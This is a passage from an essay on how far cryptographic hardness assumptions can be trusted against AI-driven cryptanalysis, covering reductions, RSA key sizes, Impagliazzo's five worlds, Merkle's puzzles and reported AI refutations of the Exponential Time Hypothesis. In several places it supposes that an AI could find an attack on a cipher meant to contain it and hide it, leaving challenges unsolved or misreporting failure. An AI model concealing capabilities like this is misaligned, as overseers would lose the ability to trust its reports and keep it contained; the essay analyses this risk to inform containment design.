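A reduction also protects only the scheme that the proof describes. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (2026), Naskrecki had AI agents generate and test attacks on published constructions before a human reviewed the results. Eight constructions failed at their stated parameters or claims. One was a commitment scheme, which should bind the sender to a hidden message, but the sender could reveal any message instead. Another was a hash function that gave the same output for two different printable messages of equal length. According to Naskrecki, every failure occurred one level above the supporting assumption, so the agents broke these schemes without solving the underlying hard problems.

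An able attacker would look for this kind of mistake first. Defenders can correct it, and a machine-checked proof makes it much less likely, provided that the formal statement describes the system people actually use.

### Proofs about restricted attackers

Mathematicians can prove that some problems are hard for attackers who use only certain operations. The best-known example concerns elliptic-curve cryptography, which uses the points of a curve and a rule for adding one point to another. Starting from a public point G, a user picks a secret number s and publishes sG, the sum of s copies of G. Computing sG is quick even when s is enormous. Recovering s from sG is called the discrete logarithm problem.

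Suppose an attacker is given the points G and sG and wants to find the secret number s. The attacker can add and subtract points and check whether two are equal, but can't use their coordinates. Every point the attacker computes then has the form asG + bG for some known a and b. The attacker learns something useful about s only when two points computed with different values of a or b are equal. If repeatedly adding G cycles through a prime number q of points, any such pair is equal for at most one value of s. After m additions there are about m²/2 pairs, so the chance of success is at most about m²/(2q). For a typical 256-bit curve, the attacker needs around 2¹²⁸ additions. Victor Shoup published this argument in 1997, and an algorithm John Pollard found in the 1970s nearly matches the bound.

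Shoup's proof holds for any attacker, however intelligent, who ignores the coordinates of the points, but a real attacker can use them. In older systems that use multiplication modulo a prime instead of a curve, the elements are ordinary numbers, and attackers can factor many of them into small primes. This allows attacks far faster than Shoup's bound. Nobody has published a comparable method for well-chosen elliptic curves. Shor's quantum algorithm avoids the bound differently, by adding points in superposition.

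Zalka's limit on quantum search has the same weakness. Such bounds are still useful because they show what kind of discovery an attack would need.

### Random keys and the hardest cases

Merkle and Hellman's scheme failed because its keys were much easier to break than the hardest instances of the problem. Lattice cryptography partly addresses this weakness. In learning with errors, one of its main problems, the task is to find secret whole numbers that nearly satisfy a set of equations. Suppose the secrets are 5 and 11, and all arithmetic keeps only remainders on division by 17. Three times the first plus seven times the second gives 7, but the published equation has 8. Ten times the first plus twice the second gives 4, but the published equation has 3. Without the errors, an attacker could find the secrets with school algebra. With hundreds of unknowns, the usual method of combining equations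 also combines the errors, until they hide the answer.

Miklós Ajtai proved in 1996 that anyone who could solve random instances of a related problem could also find fairly short vectors in every lattice, including the most difficult ones. This is called a worst-case to average-case reduction. Oded Regev proved a similar result for learning with errors in 2005, although it takes a quantum computer to turn a solution to learning with errors into a solution to the lattice problem. If some lattices are hard for quantum computers, then random keys are hard to break too, at least when they are large enough.

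This guarantee is elegant, but it offers real schemes less than its name suggests because it applies only to systems much larger than any in use. The largest lattice dimension in ML-KEM is 1,024. According to the cr.yp.to blog, a researcher once claimed that dimension 1,460 was enough for the guarantee to hold in the simpler setting of FrodoKEM, but had confused two different lattice problems. In 2023, Joel Gärtner worked out a complete proof and tried to minimize the dimension, but still needed more than 10,000.

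Efficient schemes also use structured lattices, which have extra algebraic symmetry. Their guarantees assume that problems on these lattices are hard in the worst case. In 2012, Vadim Lyubashevsky, Chris Peikert and Regev claimed very strong hardness guarantees for a version of learning with errors, assuming that worst-case problems are hard for a highly symmetrical family called ideal lattices. Bernstein thinks that no expert today would advocate relying on that assumption. Craig Gentry used ideal lattices in 2009 to build the first fully homomorphic encryption scheme, the kind of encryption Christiano's box would need. In 2025, Jean-François Biasse and Fang Song gave the details of an efficient quantum attack on Gentry's system with its standard choice of lattices.

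Nobody has used this to break the version of learning with errors that the 2012 paper defended, but one reason for trusting that version no longer holds. ML-KEM uses a less symmetrical family of lattices, and its designers cited advances in attacks on ideal lattices as a reason. Bernstein doubts that such attacks will stay limited to ideal lattices.

Bernstein also objects to treating these reductions as a special merit of lattices, since elliptic curves have a simpler one. An attacker who wants to find s from an unusually hard point sG can pick a random number r and add rG, which gives a completely random point, (s + r)G. If the attacker can solve random instances, they can find s + r and subtract r to get s. So within one curve, no secret is harder to find than a typical one. This rules out a curve with a few hard secrets and many easy ones, but it doesn't show that any of them are hard,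 and a quantum computer could find them all. Bernstein even calls such reductions an alarm bell, because attackers can exploit the symmetry that makes them possible. That seems a good reason to examine a scheme closely, but hardly a reason to prefer one without the reduction.

### Setting key sizes from the best known attack

None of these proofs establishes how long an RSA key should be. To choose a length, designers find the fastest known attack, estimate how much computation it needs at each key size, and pick a size at which the attack is infeasible.

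The best published attacks on RSA factor N by looking for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N, as 7 and 4 do for 33. For N = 1,649, the squares of 41 and 43 leave remainders of 32 and 200. Neither is a square, but their product, 6,400, is 80². The product 41 × 43 leaves a remainder of 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder. Their difference, 114 − 80 = 34, shares the factor 17 with 1,649, which is 17 × 97.

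The trick worked because 32 and 200 have only small prime factors (2 and 5), so it was easy to combine them into a number in which every prime appears an even number of times. For a large N, most remainders have a big prime factor and are useless. The number field sieve, the fastest published method for large RSA numbers on an ordinary computer, works in two number systems at once. The numbers it has to break into small primes are smaller, so more of them qualify. Its cost is roughly

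exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

The formula leaves out a correction that disappears only as N becomes very large. In practice, people adjust the estimate using how much computation past factorisations took, which gives the lower figures in the last column.

| RSA key length | Steps by the formula | Usual estimate of security |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | 2⁸⁷ | 80 bits |
| 2,048 bits | 2¹¹⁷ | 112 bits |
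| 3,072 bits | 2¹³⁹ | 128 bits |
| 15,360 bits | 2²⁶⁹ | 256 bits |

Going from 128 to 256 bits of security takes an RSA key five times as long, whereas an AES key only has to double.

An Anthropic engineer used Claude to help factor a 270-digit number in September 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026). Claude coordinated the computing and didn't find a new algorithm. By the running-time formula for the number field sieve, factoring a 1,024-bit key would take only about 30 times as much work as factoring the 270-digit number, but a 2,048-bit key would take more than 30 billion times as much. In November, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to factor 1,024-bit keys and to forge signatures with them, as Kovacs reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*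 (2026). Keys of 2,048 bits and more remained secure.

Designers can add a margin to these estimates to allow for better hardware and small improvements, but a new idea is much harder to allow for. Before the number field sieve, the best general method was the quadratic sieve, which takes about exp(√(ln N × ln ln N)) steps to factor a number N. By that formula, breaking a 2,048-bit key would take 2¹⁴⁶ steps, so the number field sieve cut the work by a factor of about 800 million.

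If somebody found a factoring method with the same constant, 1.923, but with exponents of 1/4 and 3/4 in place of 1/3 and 2/3, breaking a 2,048-bit key would take about 2⁷⁵ steps. The Bitcoin network computes that many hashes in under a minute. Nobody has published such a method for factoring, but in 2013 Antoine Joux found a method with those exponents for discrete logarithms in one family of finite number systems, and he and three colleagues soon found a faster one.

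Estimates of the work needed to break lattices have fallen more gradually. Bernstein recalls a 2010 proposal estimating that breaking lattices of dimension 256 would take about 2¹⁵⁰ operations. Many papers have since removed a few bits each, and the estimate is now far lower. Further improvements appeared in October and December 2025. In February 2026, another paper removed a few bits by using the symmetry of ML-KEM's lattices, a feature its designers had treated as no help to an attacker.

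### Assumptions that people can test

If the evidence for an assumption is that people have failed to refute it, the assumption should be one they could refute if it were false. Naor imagines a cryptographer, Alice, who presents a new signature scheme and says it is secure because forging its signatures is hard, even for someone who has seen many genuine ones. Her colleague Bob wonders whether she has just assumed that the scheme is secure.

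Naor proposed judging assumptions by whether someone could publish a challenge that an attacker could solve if the assumption were false. Ideally the challenge is short and anyone can quickly check the answer. Factoring nearly meets this standard, because a person can publish a large number and check a proposed answer by multiplying. But an attacker who could factor only one key in a million would expose a serious weakness and still almost certainly fail on a single random challenge. Naor's solution is to publish a condition that many numbers satisfy and accept the factors of any one of them. The attacker can then search for a number they can factor.

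Some assumptions cannot be refuted through a simple challenge. One, called knowledge of exponent, holds that anyone who produces a certain pair of numbers must know the exponent that yields them. Refuting it would require showing that a program produces such pairs even though the exponent cannot be recovered from the program.

In *Cryptographic Assumptions* (2015), Goldwasser and Kalai argued that security proofs are only as good as the assumptions behind them, and worried about a sharp increase in new assumptions. They wanted assumptions to be independent of the schemes that rely on them. People with no interest in a particular scheme still try to solve general problems such as factoring, and each failure is evidence for the security of every scheme that relies on the problem being hard.

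These criteria measure how easily people can test an assumption, not how likely it is to be true. Naor named the design of efficient block ciphers, such as AES, as the most prominent example without a good challenge, yet many cryptographers would trust AES sooner than the hardness of factoring. A public challenge also helps only if whoever can solve it wants people to know, and an AI that planned to use an attack later would leave the challenge unsolved.

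### How much human failure is worth

The strongest evidence for the hardness of AES and of the problems behind public-key cryptography is that many capable people have tried and failed to find a fast attack. AI Frontiers objects that the field is small and that AI systems could pursue every lead its researchers found too tedious. Zhang likewise thinks that confidence built over years of cryptanalysis needs continual reassessment as the tools improve.

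Some direct evidence supports this view. A Claude model, working largely on its own, took about 60 hours to find a weakness in HAWK that two years of expert review had missed (Birch, *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, 2026). But two years is a short time in cryptography, and mathematicians have studied factoring for centuries.

A calculation shows how much the size of the effort might matter. Suppose someone initially gives a problem a 50% chance of having a feasible attack. If an attack exists, finding it might take anywhere from one to a billion researcher-years, with each of the nine tenfold steps in that range equally likely. Two hundred people then work on the problem for five years and find nothing, which rules out the first three steps. The chance that no feasible attack exists rises from 50% to only 60%.

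If a million AI systems, each as good as a human researcher, then worked on the problem for a year, they would cover the next three steps and have a 20% chance of finding an attack. If they failed, the chance that the problem is hard would rise to 75%.

The starting figures are arbitrary, and a person who began with more confidence would end with more. But the calculation shows how slowly the evidence accumulates. A thousandfold increase in effort covers as much new ground as the first thousand researcher-years did, so a long record of failed human attempts shouldn't make anyone very sure that a far larger search will fail.

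The calculation also treats a superintelligence as a large number of ordinary researchers. This may overstate the defender's security, since a superintelligence might have ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would reach. People in one field also tend to learn the same techniques and give up at the same places, so a thousand researcher-years may contain much less than a thousand years of independent searching. But AI systems learn from the same literature and may inherit some of the same habits.

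AI has settled several questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis and VP versus VNP. In those two cases, the answer was the one most specialists expected. Specialists also expect factoring to be hard for ordinary computers, and they could be right even though long efforts to prove it have failed. But they have been wrong about other conjectures, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how long certain logic puzzles take to solve.

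I would discount the record of failed human attacks most for new problems that have a lot of algebraic structure and that few people have studied, and much less for old problems that researchers in several fields have worked on.

### When AI effort fails

A serious AI search that finds no attack is better evidence of hardness than the record of human attempts alone, because it is closer to what a superintelligence would do. Naskrecki reported eight targets that failed and three on which the agents found no attack. AI can also produce positive results. Anthropic released four papers on lattices at the end of November 2026, one describing a new quantum attack and three supporting the security of lattice-based encryption (Martin, 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

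In 2000, NIST published a set of elliptic curves that depended on unexplained "seed" numbers from the National Security Agency. Some people suspected that the agency had chosen the seeds to give the curves a secret weakness. They had some reason to, because the agency did put a backdoor in a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, as Cook notes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (2026). In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced that the seeds came from timestamps. Valsorda reproduced the result and explained in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) that someone had fed the time of day into an ordinary random number generator in 1997 and 1998. Choosing from every moment in those two years would have given the agency barely 30 bits of freedom, and the technique that critics had described needed 70. This makes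 a deliberate backdoor much less plausible, though it doesn't show that the discrete logarithm problem is hard.

Failed searches for an attack support a hardness assumption only if people hear about them. Birch remarks that OpenAI's list of 376 AI-written mathematics papers included no cryptography. An outsider can't tell whether the company's models tried and failed, never tried, or succeeded and kept quiet. According to Newsroom America, Aaronson wrote in November 2026 that he was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had important unpublished results on code-breaking. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, was more inclined to think that the labs weren't withholding breakthroughs. In early December, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quoted a *Wall Street Journal* report that AI companies had privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption systems. Government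 agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The public record is therefore incomplete, and a lab's silence is weak evidence that a cipher is safe.

A useful report of an AI's failed search for an attack would include the problem, the key sizes, the computing time and the approaches tried. It would also include a test of whether the same AI could rediscover known attacks that researchers had kept out of its training data. Without that test, the failure might only mean that the AI was bad at cryptanalysis.

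A model's report that it failed to break a cipher, however detailed, is least convincing when the cipher is meant to contain that model or a successor it cares about. A model that expected this would have a reason to find an attack and not mention it. Researchers could partly address the problem by comparing several independently trained models, or by examining a model's working as well as its answer.

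## Which kinds of cryptography would survive better mathematics

A new algorithm might break a single cipher, a whole family of them, or nearly every cipher. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) describes five possible worlds, which differ in which problems are easy and therefore in what cryptography can exist. Nobody has proved which of these worlds we live in.

Impagliazzo illustrated them with a story about a Professor Grouse, who wants revenge on the young Carl Friedrich Gauss for adding up the numbers from 1 to 100 too quickly. Grouse has to set a problem that Gauss can't solve in class, and then show the class the answer. Cryptographers need a similar problem, one that is easy for whoever holds the key and infeasible for everyone else.

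### The five worlds

In Algorithmica, P = NP or something nearly as useful is true. Whenever an answer is easy to check, a computer can find it quickly, so Grouse has no chance. Computers would design optimal chips, find proofs of theorems, and break any code with a short key. Keeping a cipher's design secret wouldn't help, because a learning program could reconstruct it from a few messages and their encryptions.

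In Heuristica, hard problems exist, but finding one takes about as much work as solving it. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that takes Gauss more than a day to solve. Someone sending a secret message would be in the same position, and eavesdroppers are usually willing to spend far more effort than the people they spy on.

Pessiland has plenty of hard problems but no way to generate them together with their answers, so it has no one-way functions. Grouse can give Gauss a problem that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't solve it either. Impagliazzo thought Pessiland was the worst of his five worlds because it has neither fast algorithms nor cryptography.

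Minicrypt is Russell Impagliazzo's name for a hypothetical world in which one-way functions exist but public-key cryptography doesn't. In that world, someone can create a problem that they know the answer to but nobody else can feasibly solve. People who already share a key can talk privately, but two strangers can't agree on a secret while somebody listens to everything they say.

"A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity" uses the name Cryptomania for a hypothetical world in which public-key cryptography is possible. In that world, a teacher, Professor Grouse, and his favourite pupil could hold a conversation in front of the whole class and end up with a problem that both of them can solve but Gauss, a brilliant pupil who heard the whole conversation, can't.

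Impagliazzo ignored exact running times and assumed that if an algorithm exists, the inhabitants of his hypothetical worlds know about it. But an AI might find an algorithm that breaks public-key encryption and tell nobody, and its operators would go on using the encryption without knowing that the AI could break it.

| Safeguard | Algorithmica, Heuristica, Pessiland | Minicrypt | Cryptomania |
|---|---|---|---|
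| Encryption with a short shared key | No | Yes | Yes |
| One-way hashes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hashes that resist collisions | No | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Digital signatures | No | Yes | Yes |
| Public-key encryption | No | No | Yes |
| Homomorphic encryption | No | No | Not guaranteed |

Signatures survive in Minicrypt, even though they use a public key, because they can be made from any one-way function. Leslie Lamport found a way to do this in the 1970s. To sign a single yes or no, the signer picks two random numbers in advance and publishes the hash of each, then reveals the first number for yes or the second for no. Anyone can hash the revealed number and compare the result with the published hash, but a forger would have to reverse a hash.

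For a longer message, the signer hashes it down to 256 bits and repeats the procedure for each bit. The signature takes 8 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature, and each key can sign only one message. Ralph Merkle showed how to combine many such keys under one short published value. Barak (2017) calls signatures made from symmetric tools rather inefficient in *The Complexity of Public-Key Cryptography*, but they could be efficient enough for a robot arm that accepts only signed commands.

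If public-key encryption is impossible, so is Christiano's kind of encrypted box, even though the box has a single key holder. The box relies on homomorphic encryption, and Ron Rothblum proved in 2011 that any secret-key homomorphic encryption can be turned into public-key encryption, provided that the encrypted results of computations stay short. The key holder publishes a list of random bits along with an encryption of each. To send a 1, a stranger randomly selects encryptions whose bits add up to an odd number, and adds them together in encrypted form. To send a 0, the stranger makes the total even. An eavesdropper sees only the encrypted total and can't tell which encryptions went into it.

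### Why public-key schemes need structure

A shared-key cipher can scramble data in almost any way, as long as someone with the key can undo each step. An attacker without the key can't even encrypt. In public-key encryption, the attacker knows the complete procedure for encrypting but must still be unable to reverse it. The recipient can reverse it with a trapdoor, a secret that makes the hard direction easy. This means the public and private operations must be mathematically related, and an attacker can study that relationship.

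The key exchange that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976 shows the relationship. Suppose Alice and Bob publicly agree on the numbers 3 and 17. Alice picks the secret 6 and sends the remainder of 3⁶ on division by 17, which is 15. Bob picks the secret 7 and sends the remainder of 3⁷, which is 11. Alice computes 11⁶, Bob computes 15⁷, and both get a remainder of 8, because raising 3 to the sixth power and then the seventh gives the same result as the reverse order. Thoroughly scrambling the numbers instead of raising them to powers would make an eavesdropper's job harder, but Alice and Bob would no longer get the same number.

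Few known problems are suitable for public-key cryptography. Barak counted essentially two families of well-studied public-key schemes, one based on factoring and discrete logarithms, including elliptic curves, and the other on lattices and error-correcting codes. He considered one-way functions far more plentiful. His candidates include block ciphers, hash functions, random logic puzzles with a planted solution, and the problem of finding a group of mutual acquaintances hidden in a large random network. Homomorphic encryption is the most vulnerable to better mathematics, because all the constructions he knew of came from the second family.

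Complexity theory also offers some evidence that structure makes problems easier. *Structure Versus Hardness Through the Obfuscation Lens* (2022) points out that structure often puts problems in relatively low complexity classes. For example, if the question is whether a number has a prime factor below 1,000, a list of all its prime factors proves the answer, whether yes or no. For NP-complete problems, every yes has a short proof, but most theorists doubt that every no has one. This sets factoring apart from the problems that theorists are most confident are hard, though it doesn't make factoring easy.

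### How Shor's algorithm uses the structure

Shor's quantum algorithm factors a number by finding a repeating pattern. The powers of 7 leave these remainders on division by 33:

7, 16, 13, 25, 10, 4, 28, 31, 19, 1

The list then starts again, so its period is 10. Halfway through, the fifth power leaves 10, and 10² leaves 1. So 33 divides 10² − 1, which is 9 × 11. The 9 shares the factor 3 with 33, and the 11 is the other factor. (For some starting numbers this fails, and the attacker tries another.)

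For a 600-digit number, the period is usually hundreds of digits long, so no ordinary computer could list the remainders. A quantum computer can prepare a superposition of many exponents and compute the remainders for all of them together. In the toy case, 2,048 exponents are enough. If the machine measures the remainder and gets 16, it is left with a superposition of the exponents that produce 16 (2, 12, 22, 32 and so on). Measuring the exponent at this point would give one of these at random, which wouldn't reveal the spacing between them.

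The algorithm therefore applies a quantum Fourier transform first, which makes the amplitudes add up at values that match the spacing and nearly cancel elsewhere. The likely results are close to multiples of 2,048/10, or 204.8. If the machine gives 614, the attacker looks for a simple fraction close to 614/2,048, finds 3/10, and learns that the period is 10.

Elliptic curves have a repeating pattern too. Given the points G and sG, the attacker computes aG + b(sG) for many pairs of numbers a and b. Adding s to a and subtracting 1 from b leaves the result unchanged, so finding the repeat reveals the secret s. The rule for adding points, which lets two people agree on a key, also produces the pattern.

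Longer keys do little to stop Shor's algorithm. Schneier (2018) noted in *Cryptography after the Aliens Land* that doubling the key length makes the attack only about eight times harder. Nobody has found a pattern in AES comparable to the one Shor's algorithm exploits, so a quantum attacker is left with Grover's algorithm, which gives a much weaker speedup.

Later results suggest that structure is a risk in the second family as well. Anthropic's new quantum attack works on some structured lattices but not on unstructured ones. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, the attack gains its advantage by exploiting the algebraic structure. That advantage appears only when the lattices are large enough, and the new attack is much slower than the old ones against the standards at their present sizes.

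Elliptic curves may also have lost some of their security against ordinary computers. When the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum schemes in December 2026, it told operators to look out for curves other than two large ones. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, took this as a hint that someone had weakened the common 256-bit curves, and later added that a reliable source had told him this had happened to one of them. Officials have not confirmed it. Britain's cybersecurity agency said only that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

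### Mathematically advanced aliens

In the 2018 essay, Schneier imagined aliens with enough mathematical theory to break all encryption. He thought public-key cryptography might be vulnerable to them because it is "all number theory". He could not imagine symmetric cryptography collapsing, because it is "so much nonlinear muddle" and so easy to make more complex. His example was a version of AES with a 512-bit key and 128 rounds of scrambling, where the real cipher has 10 to 14.

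The cryptographer Matthew Green draws a similar contrast when discussing AI. Designers deliberately make symmetric ciphers messy so they are quick to apply but very hard to untangle, and Green doubts that many extra hours of machine intelligence alone will change this. Public-key cryptography, in his view, depends on a handful of convenient mathematical objects that too few people have studied. The attacks in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) fit this view, since Claude did far more damage to HAWK, which uses lattices, than to a shortened version of AES.

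Barak imagines that a mathematician named Dieter Chor found a fast way to factor integers and compute discrete logarithms in December 1977, a few months after RSA became public. People might then have decided that public-key encryption was too good to be true and distrusted every later proposal. Barak doubts that our actual evidence that public-key encryption is secure is much better. There is a fast quantum algorithm for factoring and discrete logarithms, and nobody has ruled out a fast classical one.

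### Could AI show that we live in Minicrypt?

In a September 2026 article, AI Frontiers argues that a superintelligent adversary could defeat cryptographic safeguards, noting that proposed post-quantum schemes have often failed. In 2022, researchers broke one called SIKE in about an hour on a standard PC. In August 2026, an attack developed with AI assistance brought the estimated computing resources needed to break McEliece, a scheme nearly 50 years old, below NIST's thresholds. These failures might share a cause, since any structure clean enough to let strangers agree on a secret may also let an eavesdropper find it.

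SIKE's users had to publish extra points on their curves so that both could arrive at the same key, and the attack that broke SIKE used those points. As Ornes (2023) explained in *Inside the quest for unbreakable encryption*, the problem behind the scheme may still be hard to reverse.

But new schemes would often fail in Cryptomania too, because most new schemes are bad. To show that we live in Minicrypt, an AI would have to prove that one-way functions exist, which would also prove P ≠ NP, and then show how to break every possible method of agreeing on a key in public. Impagliazzo wasn't sure how anyone could start on the second task. It is much easier to imagine an AI breaking every known public-key scheme without proving that no other could work.

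AI Frontiers also describes a way to lose public-key encryption without any such proof. NIST estimates that replacing a widely used algorithm takes 10 to 20 years. If AI kept breaking replacements faster than that, the effect would be much the same as living in Minicrypt. People could still sign software and encrypt files, but they would need to exchange their first keys in person or through a company they trusted. Mobile phones already work this way, using a secret that the phone company puts on the SIM card beforehand. To avoid trusting one company, users could split each key among five companies and require any three to cooperate.

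Losing key exchange would do less harm to a containment scheme than to the web, because operators in the same building can hand each other a key.

### Merkle's puzzles

In 1974, Merkle proposed a way to agree on a secret key in public without relying on any special mathematical structure. Suppose Alice writes a million puzzles, each of which hides a different random key and takes up to a million guesses to solve. She sends them all to Bob, who picks one at random, solves it and sends back a hash of the key inside. Alice compares it with the hashes of her million keys to find out which one he has.

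An eavesdropper, Eve, sees the puzzles and the hash but doesn't know which puzzle Bob chose. She has to solve them one after another until she finds a key with the right hash, which could take a million times a million guesses. In general, Alice and Bob each do about n steps of work and Eve does about n².

The next table assumes that Alice and Bob can each perform a billion steps a second, that a puzzle takes up 32 bytes, and that Eve has hardware as fast as the Bitcoin network.

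| Steps for Alice or Bob | Time for Alice or Bob | Data sent | Steps for Eve | Time for Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | a thousandth of a second | 32 megabytes | 10¹² | a billionth of a second |
| 10⁹ | 1 second | 32 gigabytes | 10¹⁸ | a thousandth of a second |
| 10¹² | 17 minutes | 32 terabytes | 10²⁴ | 16 minutes |
| 10¹⁴ | 28 hours | 3.2 petabytes | 10²⁸ | 111 days |

To keep one key secret for four months, Alice and Bob would have to compute for more than a day and send more data than most companies own. The 100,000-chip data centre in the earlier example could break the one-second version in 17 minutes. If Eve's hardware becomes a hundred times faster, Alice and Bob have to do ten times as much work to keep up. With AES, they would only need to add seven bits to the key.

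Merkle pointed out that progress in hardware favours the users. If everyone's computers become a thousand times faster, Alice and Bob can use a thousand times as many steps. Eve then has a million times as much work to do but is only a thousand times faster. This argument is sound if both sides get the same improvement, but it doesn't answer the standing objection, which concerns an attacker whose computers are far faster than the users'. Alice and Bob would also need faster connections, because they have to send about as much data as they do work, as *On the Communication Complexity of Key-Agreement Protocols* (2021) observes.

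No protocol can do much better than Merkle's if Alice and Bob treat the one-way function as a black box, meaning that they feed it inputs and read the outputs without using anything about how it works inside. In 1989, Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich proved that Eve never needs much more than n⁶ steps to break such a protocol, where n is the number of steps it takes to run. That left room for a protocol that takes 10⁹ steps to run and 10⁵⁴ to break, which would be enough security. Barak and Mahmoody (2008), in *Merkle's Key Agreement Protocol is Optimal*, ruled this out by proving that Eve can always succeed with a number of tries proportional to n². A 10⁹-step protocol would therefore offer roughly 10¹⁸ steps of security, the same as Merkle's.

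The proof relies on Alice and Bob having only one advantage over Eve, which is the set of inputs that both of them have tried. Eve follows the conversation and works out how likely it is that Alice or Bob has tried each input. She then tries every input that has at least about a one in n chance of being one they tried. Alice and Bob tried no more than 2n inputs between them, so Eve can't make many more than 2n² tries before she runs out of likely ones. By then she has very probably found all the inputs they have in common, and therefore the key.

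The theorem counts only the times Eve uses the function. Working out the probabilities might take her an enormous amount of other computation, so the theorem limits what designers can prove more than it provides a practical attack. It also doesn't rule out constructions that use the function's inner workings. In 2013, Amit Sahai and Brent Waters found one that builds public-key encryption from a one-way function and a method for making programs unreadable while they still run. The known methods for making programs unreadable in this way need structured problems of their own.

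If Eve has a quantum computer, she can use Grover's algorithm to break Merkle's original protocol in about n steps, which leaves no useful gap between her work and that of the honest parties. Other researchers have designed a version that takes her nearly n^1.5 steps.

### Messiness is not a proof

Having many candidate one-way functions protects against an attack on any one of them, but not against a general method for reversing functions. Leonid Levin described a function that treats part of its input as a program, runs it on the rest for a limited time, and outputs the program and its result. If any one-way function exists, Levin's is also hard to reverse, at least on a noticeable share of inputs. So anyone who could reliably reverse it could reverse every candidate, however messy. Barak considers the evidence against such a method very strong, but that evidence consists mainly of failures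 to find one.

A cipher can also have more structure than it appears to. Shifting each letter by 3 and then by 5 is the same as shifting it by 8, so a thousand rounds of Caesar's cipher are no stronger than one. Modern designers avoid steps that combine this way, but they can't prove that no subtler simplification exists. The substitution step in AES, for example, comes from a short algebraic formula. In 2002, Nicolas Courtois and Josef Pieprzyk wrote AES-128 as 8,000 quadratic equations in 1,600 unknowns and proposed a way to solve them. Other researchers concluded that the method wouldn't work as described, but a better mathematician might find one that does.

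Some simple symmetric designs have the kind of pattern that quantum computers are good at finding. The Even–Mansour cipher combines a message with one key, applies a fixed public scrambling, and combines the result with a second key. In 2012, Hidenori Kuwakado and Masakatu Morii showed that a quantum computer can find the keys quickly by looking for a hidden period. The attacker has to send superpositions of messages through the victim's own encryption device, which ordinary devices don't allow. But the example shows that a cipher can be vulnerable to Shor's kind of attack even if it has no public key.

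Designers of symmetric ciphers can trade speed for security in a way that public-key designers can't. Barak points out that a secure cipher is much easier to build if it can be a hundred times slower, for example with 1,000 rounds instead of 10. In a public-key scheme, extra scrambling would destroy the relationship between the two keys, so the designer has to use longer keys or look for a different mathematical problem. Barak also warns that even a fairly mild advance against lattices could force public keys to grow to the square of their present length, and that people can't simply put a million-bit key into a protocol designed for thousand-bit keys.

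## The difference between a theoretical attack and a practical one

An asymptotic result describes how the computing resources an attack needs grow as inputs become arbitrarily large. Concrete security is an estimate of the resources needed to break a scheme at the key size people use. In late 2026, AI models produced two remarkable asymptotic results on problems that cryptographers care about, but neither has made any cipher in use easier to break.

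Suppose the best known attack on a cipher with n-bit keys takes 2^(n/10) steps, and somebody finds a new one that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps. A theorist would say the new attack breaks the cipher, because the number of steps is only a fixed power of n.

| Key length n | Old attack, 2^(n/10) steps | New attack, n¹⁰⁰ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2¹⁰ | 2⁶⁶⁴ |
| 1,000 | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2⁹⁹⁷ |
| 10,000 | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 2¹³²⁹ |
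| 100,000 | 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 2¹⁶⁶¹ |

The number of steps the old attack needs grows faster with key length, but it stays below the new attack's until keys reach about 13,700 bits. At that length, either attack takes around 2¹³⁷⁵ steps, far more than Lloyd's estimate of the number of operations the universe has ever performed. An attacker who can perform 2¹⁰⁰ steps can use the old attack on 1,000-bit keys but the new one only on 2-bit keys.

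Asymptotic proofs of security have the same gap, which is why the worst-case guarantee for lattices doesn't cover ML-KEM.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The first of the two results concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. It has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of rules such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". Each rule names at most three variables and is satisfied if at least one part is correct. The task is to decide whether some setting of the variables satisfies every rule. The problem is NP-complete, so a fast enough method for solving it would also find cipher keys.

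Trying every setting of n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains that a method from 1985 needs only about 1.618ⁿ steps, and that later methods lowered the base to about 1.31. All these methods still take exponential time, because each extra variable multiplies the work by a fixed factor.

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that, for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem in 2^(cn) steps, even allowing an extra factor of any fixed power of the problem's length. This is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of published lower bounds that assume it in the hundreds, if not thousands.

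The hypothesis is false. According to Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found an algorithm that refutes it on 16 October 2026. The model wrote 14 million tokens, or word fragments, without human input. The o(n) in the title stands for an exponent that eventually falls below every fixed fraction of n as n grows. The algorithm also counts all the settings that satisfy the rules, which is a harder problem, and the proof has passed the proof checker Lean.

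On 26 October, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found its own refutation of Impagliazzo and Paturi's conjecture. The company asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead the effort to understand it, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi to help. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable (许, 2026, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, *China Science Daily*), so the team prepared a clearer one before publication.

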